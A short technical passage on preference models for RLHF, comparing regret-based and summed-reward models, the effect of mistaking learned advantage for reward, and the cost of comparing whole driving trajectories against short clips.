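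The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in fields they do not know well. It is also harder to use than the summed-reward model, because the program has to estimate the best available return under every reward function it considers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) says the summed-reward model remains appealing because it is simple and a lot of research already builds on it.

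*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people's preferences are based on regret but the program assumes they are based on summed rewards. The program then learns each action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other, and treats it as a reward. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the advantage equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with the optimal value function V as the potential. A perfect fit would therefore rank complete trajectories from the same start correctly. However, small errors of the same sign at every step could bring back the bias towards long or short episodes.

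The two models make the same predictions when both trajectories have the same start, run to a terminal state and involve no chance. Comparing whole drives would therefore avoid much of the problem and include the late crashes that short clips leave out. However, watching 12 ten-minute drives takes two hours, compared with two minutes for 12 ten-second clips. Shi and Knox propose instead describing each drive by its outcomes, such as its duration and any collisions, but nobody has yet tested their version on people.
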